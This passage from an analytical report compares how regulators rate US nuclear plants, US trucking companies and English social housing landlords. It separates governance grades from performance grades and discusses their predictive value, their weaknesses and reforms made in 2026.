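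The NRC has since checked twice whether cross-cutting problems give early warning, and reached different conclusions. In 2014, staff concluded that formal cross-cutting issues did not precede a decline in performance, and they raised the threshold for a theme from four findings to six. Gavrilas, then the NRC's top staff official, cites a later review that found plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to leave column 1 within the next year, and nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have led towards an accident.

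The two results may not conflict, because a theme comes much earlier than a formal issue. But a plant needs many findings to reach a theme, and the number of findings alone might predict trouble, regardless of their labels. Comparing plants with similar numbers of findings would show whether the labels improve the prediction. Themes have also become rare. Plants crossed the current thresholds only 18 times between 2015 and 2025, whereas the old threshold would have produced 89 themes.

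### When nearly everything is green

According to UCS, the US Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that the performance indicators were Green more than 99% of the time. Inspection findings are almost as uniform. In 2022 the NRC issued 376 Green findings (98% of the total) and seven more serious ones.

The columns used to separate plants better than they do now. In the first decade, an average of 80 reactors were in column 1 and 23 were in other columns. Ten reactors never left column 1, and 20 spent at least 40% of the decade outside it. By 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category and the other five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

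UCS suspected that even the earlier differences reflected the supply of inspectors, because each of the NRC's four regions averaged five or six reactors outside column 1. The regions differed in size, but these averages were all between 19% and 25% of a region's reactors. We would expect roughly the same pattern if reactors everywhere had similar chances of being outside column 1, so UCS's explanation isn't needed to account for it.

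Plants probably did get safer. King, who succeeded Gavrilas, reports in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that events that could have led towards an accident fell by about 60% over 25 years. Since 2020, emergency reactor shutdowns have run at roughly half their early rate, despite a slight recent rise. Both counts involve less judgment than inspection findings do. Findings worse than Green fell further, by about 70%, but King attributes part of that drop to new security thresholds and much of it to plant modifications that made any given failure less dangerous.

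Even if the industry has improved, a grade that nearly every plant gets is little help to a member of the public comparing two plants. The NRC designed the colours to help it decide when to step in, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that most plants get the same one. In 2008 the commissioners had to ask staff to explain more clearly what Green meant.

The serious grades also tend to come late. Gavrilas counted 84 findings worse than Green from 2015 to 2024. About 65% came to light when the fault became apparent on its own or during follow-up work such as event investigations. The other 35% came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety.

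### The 2026 changes

A law passed in 2024 and an executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to make its oversight more efficient and less burdensome. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the first set of changes, which the commissioners approved on 26 January. White findings no longer accumulate, so a plant with five stays in column 2, the same as a plant with one. Staff argued that no plant had reached column 3 through accumulated Whites since 2015. They also acknowledged that a declining plant might now wait longer for a tougher inspection, and would miss the NRC's independent check on its safety culture.

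White findings that operators identify themselves now stay out of the matrix, although inspectors still check the repairs. Perhaps 20% of past White findings would have qualified for this exclusion. The change rewards operators for looking for problems, but it leaves known failures out of the performance grade. A separate governance grade would have let regulators reward the search and still count the failures.

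The 23 cross-cutting labels are also reduced to the three broad areas. Inspectors had found it hard to choose among the 23, and the choice took more effort as a plant neared a threshold. Staff had considered dropping the labels entirely, but kept them because they are the only part of the process that tracks safety culture.

The second set of changes reduces inspection. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the commissioners approved a smaller inspection programme on 25 March. Together with other recent and planned changes, it cuts routine inspection by 38%, which would take a typical two-reactor site from about 2,000 hours a year to roughly 1,250. The team inspection of how operators find and fix their own problems, which Davis-Besse passed in 2001, will take place every three years instead of two, with two fewer inspectors. The commissioners had rejected the longer interval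 in 2023.

NRC staff had planned to build better performance indicators first and cut only the inspections that these made unnecessary. Soon after they started, industry representatives pointed out that the NRC already had access to plenty of plant data, and staff dropped the work on indicators and moved on to the cuts.

The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the reductions by citing the industry's record and the many inspections that take a lot of time and find very little. Two resident inspectors will remain at each plant, which provides some protection against another Davis-Besse. But the areas losing hours include emergency preparedness and radiation protection, where scheduled inspections produced some of the serious findings of the past decade. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), an NRC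 employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find."

The NRC will also write up fewer findings of very low significance. Each theme requires a fixed number of labelled findings, so themes will become even rarer unless the thresholds change. The commissioners have asked staff to reconsider those thresholds.

The NRC has also been reporting less on its own oversight process. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, notes that the agency suspended its annual self-assessment reports to the commissioners for 2024 and 2025, though it still published its metrics. The commissioners have ordered a later review of the combined effect of the changes, and staff may restore inspections if safety declines significantly. A drop in inspection findings won't show whether safety has declined, because fewer hours of inspection would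 also reduce findings. Emergency shutdowns would be a better guide, because the NRC learns of them no matter how few inspectors it sends.

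## US trucking: management audits and roadside safety records

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates interstate trucks and buses in the United States. Unlike the NRC, it still grades how companies manage safety. This grade, called the safety fitness rating, follows an audit of management controls and is close to a governance rating. FMCSA's Safety Measurement System (SMS) ranks companies by roadside violations and crashes and is close to a performance rating. FMCSA uses SMS to decide which companies to investigate, but it can declare a company unfit to operate only on the basis of an Unsatisfactory fitness rating.

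### The fitness rating

J. J. Keller's *Appendix B to Part 385* (2026), a reprint of the federal rule, describes how the rating works. Investigators check a company's driver files, working-hours logs and maintenance records for breaches of "acute" and "critical" regulations. A single breach of an acute regulation, such as using a driver known to have tested positive for drugs, adds one point against the company. Breaches of a critical regulation add a point only if they form a pattern, meaning more than one breach, with breaches in at least 10% of the records examined. A pattern of breaking the limits on working hours adds two points.

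FMCSA adds up the points separately for five factors: general, driver, operational, vehicle and hazardous materials. A factor is rated Satisfactory with no points, Conditional with one, and Unsatisfactory with two or more.

The sixth factor is the number of accidents per million miles over the past 12 months. An accident counts if someone died or needed immediate treatment away from the scene, or if a vehicle needed towing. A carrier (the regulator's word for a trucking or bus company) fails this factor if it had at least two accidents and a rate above 1.5. For carriers that work entirely within a 100-mile radius, usually in cities, the limit is 1.7. Both limits are roughly double the averages from 1994 to 1996.

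| Unsatisfactory factors | Conditional factors | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | Two or fewer | Satisfactory |
| None | Three or more | Conditional |
| One | Two or fewer | Conditional |
| One | Three or more | Unsatisfactory |
| Two or more | Any number | Unsatisfactory |

A carrier can be rated Unsatisfactory for failing two management factors even if it has never had a crash, but no number of accidents alone can lead to that rating, because accidents affect only one factor. Roadside results also affect the vehicle factor, which starts at Conditional if inspectors ordered at least 34% of the carrier's inspected vehicles off the road. The fitness rating therefore combines governance and operational performance but gives governance most of the weight.

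GAO's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014) reports that FMCSA and its state partners conducted 6,641 full on-site reviews in fiscal 2012, in an industry of more than 531,000 active carriers. At that pace, reviewing every carrier once would take about 80 years.

### The Safety Measurement System

SMS covers many more carriers because it relies on roadside inspections. There were about 2.9 million inspections in a recent 12-month period, according to FreightWaves' *SONAR Launches Carrier Safety Dashboard* (2026). Every month FMCSA scores carriers in up to seven categories: unsafe driving, crashes, working hours, vehicle maintenance, drugs and alcohol, hazardous materials, and driver fitness, which covers licences, training and medical certificates.

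FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) gives the calculation. Each violation has a severity weight from 1 to 10, and in some categories a violation that takes a driver or vehicle off the road gets two extra points. FMCSA multiplies the weight by 3 if the violation happened in the past six months, by 2 if it happened six to 12 months ago, and by 1 if it is up to two years old. It then adds up the results and divides by exposure:

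measure = weighted violations or crashes ÷ exposure

For most categories, exposure is the time-weighted number of relevant inspections. For unsafe driving and crashes, it is the number of vehicles, adjusted for mileage. Inspections would be a poor measure of exposure for unsafe driving because speeding often prompts the inspection.

FMCSA then groups carriers with similar numbers of inspections, violations or crashes, and ranks the carriers in each group from 0 to 100, with 100 the worst. An ordinary freight carrier gets an alert at the 65th percentile for unsafe driving, crashes or working hours, and at the 80th for the other categories. A carrier also gets an alert in a category, whatever its percentile, if investigators found an acute or critical violation in that category within the past year. An alert can lead to a warning letter or an investigation. The audit and roadside systems therefore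 each use some of the other's evidence.

### One carrier, two assessments

A hypothetical long-distance freight carrier has 20 tractor-trailers that together drive 2.4 million miles a year. In the past six months, it had one crash that caused an injury and one that only required a vehicle to be towed. It had two more tow-away crashes in the six months before that, and none in the year before those.

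For the fitness rating, the carrier's accident rate is 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.67 per million miles, so it fails the accident factor. Suppose an investigator also finds that five of 60 driving logs are false, or 8.3%, which is too few for a pattern. If everything else is in order, the carrier has one Unsatisfactory factor and gets a Conditional rating. A sixth false log would bring the share to 10%, which counts as a pattern, adds two points and makes a second factor Unsatisfactory. The overall rating would then be Unsatisfactory, and the carrier would have 45 or 60 days to improve its rating or stop operating across state lines.

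For crashes, SMS gives a weight of 2 to an injury or death and 1 to a towing crash. With the time weights, the total is

(2 × 3) + (1 × 3) + (1 × 2) + (1 × 2) = 13

The trucks average 120,000 miles each, so the mileage adjustment is 1 + (120,000 − 80,000) ÷ 133,333 = 1.3. Exposure is 20 × 1.3 = 26, and the crash measure is 13 ÷ 26 = 0.5. FMCSA ranks the carrier on this measure against other tractor-trailer carriers with four to six crashes. The carrier could improve and still get a worse percentile if its peers improved faster, whereas the fitness rating compares the carrier with a fixed limit.

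Carriers report their own mileage, and GAO found that more than half had reported none. Without a recent mileage figure, this carrier's adjustment would be 1 and its measure would be 0.65. If it claimed 160,000 miles per truck, its measure would fall to 0.41 without any change in safety.

### Small carriers and sparse data

About two-thirds of the carriers GAO studied had fewer than four vehicles, and a single violation can greatly change the score of a firm that small. For trucks of average use, a recent unsafe driving violation with a severity weight of 5 adds 15 to the measure of a carrier with one truck, but 0.15 to the measure of a carrier with 100 trucks.

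FMCSA gives a carrier no percentile score for unsafe driving until three of its inspections have found unsafe driving violations. GAO points out that a one-truck carrier with two such inspections has no score, but that a third would probably put it over the alert threshold. Among carriers with an unsafe driving score, 96% of those with one truck were over the threshold, compared with 10% of those with 51 to 100 trucks.

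For unsafe driving, FMCSA forms peer groups by the number of inspections with violations, although the groups are supposed to allow for differences in exposure. A carrier with one truck can therefore share a group with a carrier that has 100 trucks if each has three such inspections. For the same violations and similar mileage per truck, the small carrier's measure is 100 times as high.

FMCSA argues that a small carrier gets a score only after several violations, which is a lot for one or two trucks. This is partly right. One-truck carriers with clean records get no score, so the 96% doesn't mean that FMCSA flags nearly every small firm. But one more violation can move a firm from no score to the priority list, even though the firm hasn't become much more dangerous.

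GAO tested whether SMS predicts crashes by calculating scores for about 315,000 carriers from data for December 2007 to December 2009, then counting their crashes over the next 18 months. FMCSA's method identified 7,201 carriers as high risk. These carriers had 8.4 crashes per 100 vehicles, about two and a half times the average for all the carriers studied, but only 39% of them had a crash.

GAO then tried scoring only carriers with at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category. This method identified 6,007 carriers as high-risk, and 67% of them had crashes. The high-risk group accounted for 22,961 crashes, compared with 12,624 under the earlier method.

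Much of this improvement probably comes from choosing bigger companies. GAO's figures imply an average of about 46 vehicles per high-risk carrier under its own method and 21 under FMCSA's, and a company with more trucks is more likely to have at least one crash. The crash rate per 100 vehicles was nearly the same under both methods. A one-truck carrier with the high-risk group's crash rate would have about a 92% chance of having no crash in the 18 months, so a clean record doesn't show that FMCSA was wrong to flag it. GAO's method would help an agency find the companies with the most crashes, but these results don't show that it would help a shipper choose a carrier whose trucks crash less often.

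### Which categories predict crashes

GAO also compared carriers above and below the alert threshold in each category, using FMCSA's method. The figures are crashes per 100 vehicles during the 18 months.

| Category | Above threshold | Below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Unsafe driving | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Working hours | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Hazardous materials | 5.5 | 3.5 |
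| Drugs and alcohol | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Driver fitness | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Past crashes and bad driving were the best guides to future crashes. In two categories, driver fitness and drugs and alcohol, the carriers that FMCSA flagged crashed less than the others. Sparse data may explain the drugs and alcohol result, since it reversed when GAO left out carriers with little data. The driver fitness result did not reverse. Many violations in that category concern licences and medical certificates, so a rater shouldn't assume that a company with its documents in order has fewer crashes. Management may still matter a great deal, because working hours and vehicle maintenance both predicted crashes, and both depend on how a company schedules and repairs its trucks.

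Most kinds of violation were too rare to test for a relationship with crashes. GAO examined about 750 regulations, and for each of 593 of them, fewer than 1% of carriers had a violation. Violations of only two regulations had a substantial and consistent relationship with crashes. FMCSA's own 2014 test, which looked at groups of carriers, was more favourable. Carriers with at least one alert went on to have a crash rate 79% higher than carriers with none.

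GAO did not test the fitness rating, so its study can't show which of the two assessments predicts crashes better. The federal rule says that acute and critical violations usually go with higher accident rates, but gives no figures.

States also differ in how often they inspect and how readily they cite certain violations. The American Trucking Associations told FMCSA that scores often reflect where a carrier operates instead of how safely it operates. FMCSA tested an adjustment for these differences and concluded that it would not help identify high-risk carriers. The agency also wants states to be free to target local problems.

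### The National Academies' model

In 2017 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended that FMCSA develop a model based on item response theory. Exam boards use this theory to estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. For trucking, the model would treat a carrier's overall lack of safety as a hidden quantity, *u*, and estimate it from the pattern of violations. In a common version of the theory, the chance that an inspection finds a particular violation is

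1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*u* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the level of *u* at which the violation has a 50% chance of appearing, and *a* is how sharply the violation separates safe carriers from unsafe ones. If *b* is 2 and *a* is 1, a carrier with *u* = 0 has a 12% chance of the violation and a carrier with *u* = 2 has a 50% chance, so finding the violation helps tell them apart. If *a* is 0.1 instead, the chances are 45% and 50%, and finding it hardly helps. The model estimates *a* and *b* from the data, so nobody has to choose severity weights. It can also show how uncertain each carrier's estimate is, which would be especially useful for small firms.

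FMCSA worked on such a model but decided against it. *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) explains that the model was too complex and did not accurately identify the carriers that needed attention. Few commenters mentioned the decision. Most of those who did agreed with it, and the industry groups among them wanted a method carriers could understand. The Truck Safety Coalition suggested running the model alongside SMS. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a model that only helps inspectors decide where to look doesn't need to be as easy to explain as a public grade.

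FMCSA instead approved simpler changes. It will combine 959 violation codes into 116 groups, reduce the severity scale to 1 or 2, and calculate percentiles without fixed peer groups, so that a carrier's percentile no longer jumps when it moves from one group to another. Drug and alcohol violations will move into the unsafe driving category because there are too few to support a separate category. FMCSA estimates that the carriers it would flag under the new method have 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, 10% more than those it flags now. The national rate is 5.00.

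### Crashes the carrier could not have prevented

SMS originally counted every reportable crash, including those in which another driver ran into a properly driven truck. Since 2020, FMCSA has left out crashes that its reviewers find the carrier could not have prevented. The carrier has to submit the evidence, and only certain kinds of crash are eligible. Excluded crashes stay on the public website with the label "Reviewed – Not Preventable".

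The fitness rating has moved in the opposite direction, with an accident factor that was once based on preventable accidents and now includes all recordable ones. FHWA, the highway agency then in charge, proposed the change in 1997. A carrier can still contest its rating with "compelling evidence" that its accident rate is unfair. For this purpose, an accident is preventable if a driver with normal judgment and foresight could have foreseen it and avoided it without risking another.

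Suppose a car caused the imaginary carrier's injury crash by running into the back of a parked truck. Without that crash, the carrier's accident rate falls from 1.67 to 1.25, and its fitness rating rises from Conditional to Satisfactory. Its SMS crash measure falls from 0.5 to 0.27, but its percentile may improve by less because it would now be in a group of carriers with two or three crashes instead of four to six.

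These reviews make the grades fairer to carriers that use them. But a large company can employ someone to file the evidence, while an owner who drives the company's only truck may never do so. Some differences between carriers' records will therefore be due to which carriers filed evidence.

### Why Congress withdrew the freight rankings

FMCSA used to publish percentiles for five of the seven categories. It withheld those for crashes and hazardous materials, so the public never saw the ranking that best predicted crashes in GAO's study. In a disclaimer, FMCSA told readers not to judge a carrier's safety by its SMS percentiles and to use the official fitness rating instead. Many ignored it. The Department of Defense included the percentiles in its criteria for hiring munitions carriers, and insurers, shippers and freight brokers used them too. Fitness ratings were probably too rare, and often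 too old, to replace the percentiles.

Carriers and many shippers objected that the percentiles were misleading. A small firm could lose customers or pay more for insurance because of one or two violations, and GAO's findings supported the complaint that many scores were unreliable. Safety groups wanted the rankings to stay public so that people who hire trucks or share the road with them could see which carriers the government considered risky. Some evidence suggests that publicity helped. An industry representative in Colorado told GAO that carriers felt pressure to improve their scores to gain an advantage over competitors.

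In December 2015 Congress sided with the carriers, and FMCSA removed percentiles and alerts for freight companies from its website. Those for bus companies are still public, as are inspection and crash records for every carrier.

The law was broader than necessary because it also hid the scores of large carriers, which had enough data for more reliable comparisons. Under GAO's stricter data requirements, only 14% of carriers would have had a score, but they accounted for 78% of crashes. Congress could have kept rankings public for carriers of that size and had FMCSA mark the rest as having too little data.

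Customers still judge carriers by the underlying records, even though the official rankings have been withdrawn. FreightWaves' *FMCSA balancing the scales for fleets challenging bad Safer data* describes shippers, brokers and insurers looking carriers up before doing business with them. In May 2026 SONAR, a freight data service, launched a commercial dashboard built on the federal crash and inspection data. Private firms can use such data to compare carriers and can set their own standards for small ones.

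### The two systems in 2026

The SMS changes that FMCSA approved in 2024 are still not in force. The current version, introduced in May 2026, keeps the seven categories, the 10-point severity scale and the old peer groups. The fitness rating also hasn't changed much. GAO reported in 2014 that FMCSA planned to let roadside data count directly towards declaring a carrier unfit, and warned that the weaknesses of sparse data would then affect decisions about who may operate. Under eCFR's *§ 385.9 Determination of a safety rating*, as it stood in August 2026, a rating still follows a compliance review using the six factors.

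This year's main reform changes how errors in the records are corrected. Carriers and others filed more than 71,000 correction requests in 2024, and the officer who wrote up a violation sometimes decided whether to remove it. Under rules FMCSA announced in April, that officer can no longer be the only person who decides, and carriers can appeal twice to people who were not previously involved. In Land Line's *FMCSA unveils ‘more fair and transparent’ DataQ system*, the president of the owner-operators' association says that a single wrong violation can be devastating for a small company. All 50 states had adopted the new process by mid-October, but The Trucker's *FMCSA* notes that no national figures yet show whether reviews have become faster or corrections more common.

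## English social housing: separate governance and tenant-service grades

In trucking, each assessment uses some of the other's evidence, and Congress hid the freight rankings from the public. England's Regulator of Social Housing comes closer to publishing two separate grades. It oversees councils and housing associations, the mostly non-profit landlords that let homes at below-market rents. A large housing association gets a governance grade (G1 to G4), a financial viability grade (V1 to V4) and, under standards in force since April 2024, a consumer grade (C1 to C4) for how well it serves its tenants. The regulator publishes these grades side by side without combining them into an overall grade, whereas the US government's star ratings for nursing homes include an overall rating.

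Councils get only a consumer grade because the governance and viability standard doesn't apply to them. Landlords with fewer than 1,000 homes get no grades.

### What the levels mean

The table condenses the definitions in the Regulator of Social Housing's *How we approach regulatory judgements and gradings*.

| Level | Governance | Financial viability | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meets requirements | Meets requirements and could cope with a wide range of setbacks | Delivers the standards overall, and finds and fixes its own problems |
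| 2 | Meets requirements but must improve some arrangements | Meets requirements but must manage material risks | Some weaknesses, needs to improve |
| 3 | Fails, and is working with the regulator to improve | Fails, and is working with the regulator to improve | Serious failings, needs significant improvement |
| 4 | Fails, and faces intervention or enforcement | Fails, and faces intervention or enforcement | Very serious failings, needs fundamental changes |

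Levels 3 and 4 are failing grades for governance and viability. The consumer definitions are less explicit, because a G2 landlord "meets our governance requirements" but the definition of C2 has no equivalent phrase. The trade press still treats C2 as a pass, as in Inside Housing's *Four landlords receive C1 grade as two upgraded to compliant*. Clarion Housing tells tenants in *Our regulatory performance* that C2 means "fully compliant", although the regulator's Kate Dodsworth, quoted in *RSH publishes latest round of judgements* (2026), wants landlords to aim for C1 "as the minimum standard".

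V2 carries less stigma. The regulator calls a move from V1 to V2 a "regrade", not a downgrade, because a landlord may have taken on more risk to build or repair homes.

A landlord graded C2 or C3 must draw up an improvement plan, which the regulator expects it to share with tenants. At C3 the regulator also checks progress intensively, and at C4 it may take enforcement action. Recovery can take years. The Regulator of Social Housing's *Regulatory Casework Review 2026* (2026) describes Christian Action (Enfield), a small London association that fell from G1 to G3 in December 2022 after nearly breaching the terms of a loan. It recruited new board members, simplified its committees and reached G2 in February 2026. Guildford council improved faster, from C3 in July 2024 to C1 in March 2026.

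### Inspections and yearly checks

The regulator inspects every large landlord over a four-year cycle. According to its *Annual Regulation Review* (2025), inspections of housing associations cover the economic and consumer standards together. Inspectors look at safety records, surveys of the homes, complaints, performance data and tenant satisfaction, and sometimes sit in on meetings. The regulator can also investigate between inspections, for example after a landlord reports a problem.

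The regulator also carries out a yearly "stability check" on each large association's finances, which can renew a governance grade on little new evidence. According to *Housing 21 (L0055)* (2026), the regulator's judgement on a large provider of housing for older people, the December 2025 check only verified that the landlord's returns did not appear inconsistent with its existing G1. The inspection behind that grade had finished in May. The regulator updates the date beside a grade after such a check, so a G1 can look more recent than the evidence for it.

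### Landlords with different grades

Livv, a landlord on Merseyside, received a C1 consumer grade in June 2026, while its governance grade fell to G2. The Regulator of Social Housing's *Four landlords get C1 consumer grade from RSH* explains that Livv had referred itself over errors in its reporting on a covenant, a condition in a loan agreement, and needed to improve its internal controls. Tenants can see from the C1 that Livv's services are sound, while lenders can see from the G2 that it still meets the governance requirements but that its figures deserve a closer look. If the regulator averaged the two grades, Livv would look the same as a landlord with G1 and C2.

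Sovereign Network Group, which has 84,000 homes, is an example of that opposite pair. Social Housing's *Three large HAs handed C2 grade as regulator finds ‘weaknesses’* reports that it kept its G1 in 2025 but received C2 because of weaknesses in its repairs service. Repairs were improving but had not reached target levels, and the regulator was satisfied with the plans to fix this. This suggests that the board is running the organisation competently and knows about the problem, but that some tenants are still waiting too long for repairs, which the G1 alone would not have shown.

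GreenSquareAccord's combination of grades is more worrying. It announced on 7 October 2026, in its investor notice *Regulatory Judgement*, that the regulator had cut its governance grade from G2 to G3 and its viability grade from V2 to V3. Its C2 grade, then almost a year old, did not change. The C2 may still be accurate, but a tenant would reasonably wonder how long a landlord that fails on governance and finances can maintain its services.

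At Phoenix, a landlord in south-east London, the governance grade was some warning of trouble with services. In August 2024 Phoenix was graded C1/G2/V2, with weaknesses in its board and internal controls. In June 2025 it reported that it had breached a covenant, and that October the regulator downgraded it to C2/G3/V2, partly because overdue fire safety work had increased.

At Anchor, the consumer grade fell first. The Regulator of Social Housing's *Gradings under review list* (2025), a public list of landlords under investigation, shows Anchor at G1/V1/C3 in February 2025. The regulator's *Anchor Hanover Group (LH4095)* (2025) shows that governance had fallen to G3 by June. The February grades alone indicated a well-governed landlord with serious failings, but the list also showed that the G1 was in doubt. Two opposite cases can't establish whether governance grades predict later service.

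### How often G1 landlords get each consumer grade

The regulator keeps its current grades in *Regulatory judgements and enforcement notices* (2015), a spreadsheet it last updated on 25 November 2026. The count below uses a small sample of those judgements, taken from four announcements: the two from May and June 2026 already mentioned, *RSH publishes latest judgements including governance downgrade for Notting Hill Genesis* (November 2024), and *Two local authorities get consumer upgrades* (around April 2026). Together they give both grades for 14 landlords at G1.

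| Announcement | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| April 2026 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| June 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

More than half of these landlords had the top governance grade without the top consumer grade, so the consumer grade adds information. It may also distinguish between landlords better than the governance grade does. In November 2024 the regulator published stability checks for 25 landlords, all of which held G1, much as nearly every US nuclear plant is rated Green.

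The sample is small and not random. Even a random sample of 14 G1 landlords would miss every C3 and C4 about 4% of the time if one in five G1 landlords had one of those grades. The sample also leaves out Anchor, which briefly held G1 and C3 together. One of the C1 grades, Housing 21's, was an upgrade from C2. Housing Management & Maintenance's *Consumer upgrades for two housing associations* reports that Livin, a C2 in the November 2024 row, has since risen to C1. Later grades may not be strictly comparable with these, because revised consumer standards took effect on 1 October 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Company Secretary Snapshot* (2026).

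The absence of C3 grades probably also reflects how the regulator defines G1. The regulator expects a G1 landlord's arrangements to work in practice, including for the risks "that impact most on tenants", so serious failings in tenants' homes are evidence that the arrangements don't work. Notting Hill Genesis and North London Muslim Housing Association each received G3 and C3 in the same judgement. Connexus, in the West Midlands, dropped to G2 when it received its C3, and Anchor kept its G1 for only four months after receiving a C3. The regulator publishes the two grades separately, but a very poor consumer grade tends to lower the governance grade too.

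The count also can't include any councils. Tandridge, Basildon and Castle Point have all received C4, but none has a governance grade to compare it with.

### Does the consumer grade measure results?

Sovereign Network Group, Housing 21 and the Liverpool landlord Torus all received C2 on the same day in 2025. Sovereign's repairs were too slow. Housing 21's repairs service was "effective and timely", but its board did not see a wide enough range of performance figures. Torus had weaknesses in showing that tenants were getting the required results. Under the earlier division for AI developers, Sovereign's problem belongs under performance and the other two belong mostly under governance. The C2 grade doesn't show this difference, so readers have to open the judgements to find it.

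The scale grades a landlord on both its results and how it manages bad ones. To earn C1, a landlord has to show that it identifies problems and plans how to fix them. A C3 landlord's arrangements aren't strong enough to put its failings right, and a C4 landlord has probably not shown that it is willing or able to do so. Castle Point got its first C3 in September 2024 for not collecting and reporting satisfaction data, which is an administrative failure. It fell to C4 that December and returned to C3 in 2026, partly because it could show that it was able to put matters right.

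Results also affect the consumer grade, especially at the lower end. Southampton received a C3 in November 2024, and 47% of the council's homes did not meet the government's Decent Homes Standard. Nottingham's C3 followed the discovery of more than 1,800 overdue repairs cases. But the consumer grade is best understood as a rating of how well a landlord manages its services, with results as part of the evidence. This is sensible for councils, because the regulator has no other grade that would record their poor oversight.

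### Tenant satisfaction measures

The regulator also requires landlords to publish tenant satisfaction measures, which are closer to a pure performance rating. Tandridge District Council's *Understanding Tenant Satisfaction Measures in Social Housing* says that 12 of the 22 measures come from tenant surveys and 10 from the landlord's records. Inside Housing's *RSH says small annual increase across all TSM scores* reports that 74% of tenants who rent were satisfied overall in 2025–26, up from 72%, and that landlords completed 83% of non-emergency repairs on time.

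The two kinds of measure can give very different impressions. In the Regulator of Social Housing's *Tenant Satisfaction Measures 2024/25*, landlords reported completing each type of required gas, fire, asbestos, water and lift check for between 97.8% and 99.7% of homes. The regulator also reported that only 36% of tenants were satisfied with how their landlord handled complaints that year.

The safety figures count checks rather than repairs, so a landlord can assess the fire risk in every building and report 100% while leaving the defects unfixed. Hopkins drew the same distinction between doing a safety activity and finding out whether the controls work. Inspectors still find landlords that carry out the checks without following up on them, and Notting Hill Genesis had a substantial backlog of overdue fire safety work. The figures also depend on the landlord's records. At Tandridge, an internal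 audit had found the information on repairs too unreliable for monitoring performance, and the council couldn't show inspectors that it had done all the necessary safety checks.

The surveys also have problems. HQM's *Learning from the TSMs* quotes a critic who calls the measures "a bit of a blunt tool". When the regulator surveyed tenants about complaints, only about a fifth of those they mentioned counted as complaints under the housing ombudsman's code. The rest were ambiguous or probably ordinary service requests, so the 36% may measure something much broader than complaint handling. Dodsworth accepts that the scores lack fine detail and recommends checking them against other information.

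Satisfaction also varies by location. London landlords had an overall satisfaction score of 64%, against a national median of 74.2%, according to Housing Today's *Repairs and maintenance services post strongest improvements*. Scores also vary with a landlord's size and with how much supported housing it has, which probably reflects tenants' ages. The regulator publishes these characteristics beside each landlord's results to make comparisons fairer, but maintains that service quality is still the main reason for the differences.

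Neither the measures nor the consumer grade can replace the other. The measures are numerical and yearly, but the landlord supplies them. Inspectors can test a landlord's claims, but the resulting grade has only four broad levels and may be years old. The Regulator of Social Housing uses the measures to decide where to look, and follows up on outliers and on data it doubts. It says it discovered one council's failings by scrutinising the council's results.

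### Self-referral

Landlords must tell the regulator about actual or potential failures to meet its standards, but doing so doesn't protect them from a poor grade. Livv lost its G1, Phoenix fell to G3, and Nottingham received C3, all after referring themselves.

A landlord that doesn't report its failings can fare worse than one that does. Inspectors found that Basildon council had long known it was falling short of the consumer standards. The regulator called its failure to report this a very serious failing and "a key driver of the C4 grade". Because councils have no governance grade, the regulator penalised the failure to report in Basildon's performance grade. Readers can't tell how much of the C4 reflects the condition of the homes and how much reflects the failure to report.

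The grades also don't consistently separate landlords that refer themselves to the regulator from those that don't. In the November 2024 announcement, West Northamptonshire received C3 after referring itself. Southwark also received C3, although it had not referred itself when more than half its homes lacked smoke alarms. Southwark's failings may have been almost serious enough for a C4, or West Northamptonshire's may have been serious enough for a C3 regardless of who reported them. Either way, the two grades don't show the difference in candour, though the regulator discusses it in the text.

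Self-referrals fell from almost 250 in 2024–25 to fewer than 200 in 2025–26. The regulator is concerned by the fall and tells any landlord that is unsure to contact it. Landlords may have had fewer problems to report, or inspectors may have found the problems first. Landlords may also have seen others downgraded after referring themselves and decided not to do the same. The threat of a worse grade for staying silent works only if landlords expect to be caught. With an inspection every four years they probably will be, but a board hoping to fix a problem quietly might still take the risk.

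### How lenders, boards and tenants use the grades

Housing associations borrow heavily, and some announce their grades to investors through the London Stock Exchange's news service. GreenSquareAccord told holders of its £400 million of bonds about its downgrades the same day. A week later, Onward Homes told holders of its £350 million of bonds about its first consumer grade, a C1, and its unchanged G1 and V2. These notices are good evidence that landlords think investors care about the grades. They don't show how much a downgrade adds to the cost of borrowing, or whether investors give the consumer grade much weight.

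Boards and executives now aim for a C1, the top consumer grade. Torus's chief executive said in 2025 that he expected a C1 to "match our G1 and V1 ratings", and Inside Housing Management's *Two landlords awarded top consumer grade in latest batch of regulatory judgements* reports that Torus later got it. Housing 21, whose chief executive had been disappointed with a C2, reached C1 in May 2026. Both landlords already had the top grades for governance and viability, so the separate consumer grade gave them something to improve.

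It is less clear how much their tenants gained. Both landlords improved their oversight, and Housing 21 also gave its board better information and told tenants more about its performance. Housing 21's repairs service was already effective when it was graded C2, so some of the improvement may have been in showing that its service was good rather than in making it better. Comparing each landlord's satisfaction scores before and after an upgrade would help to settle this.

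Tenants have less use for the grades than lenders do, because a social tenant usually can't easily move to a landlord with a better grade. But tenants can use a C2 or C3 to ask for the improvement plan and hold the landlord to it. That is harder if the landlord describes C2 as full compliance, although Clarion's page also lists what it needs to improve.

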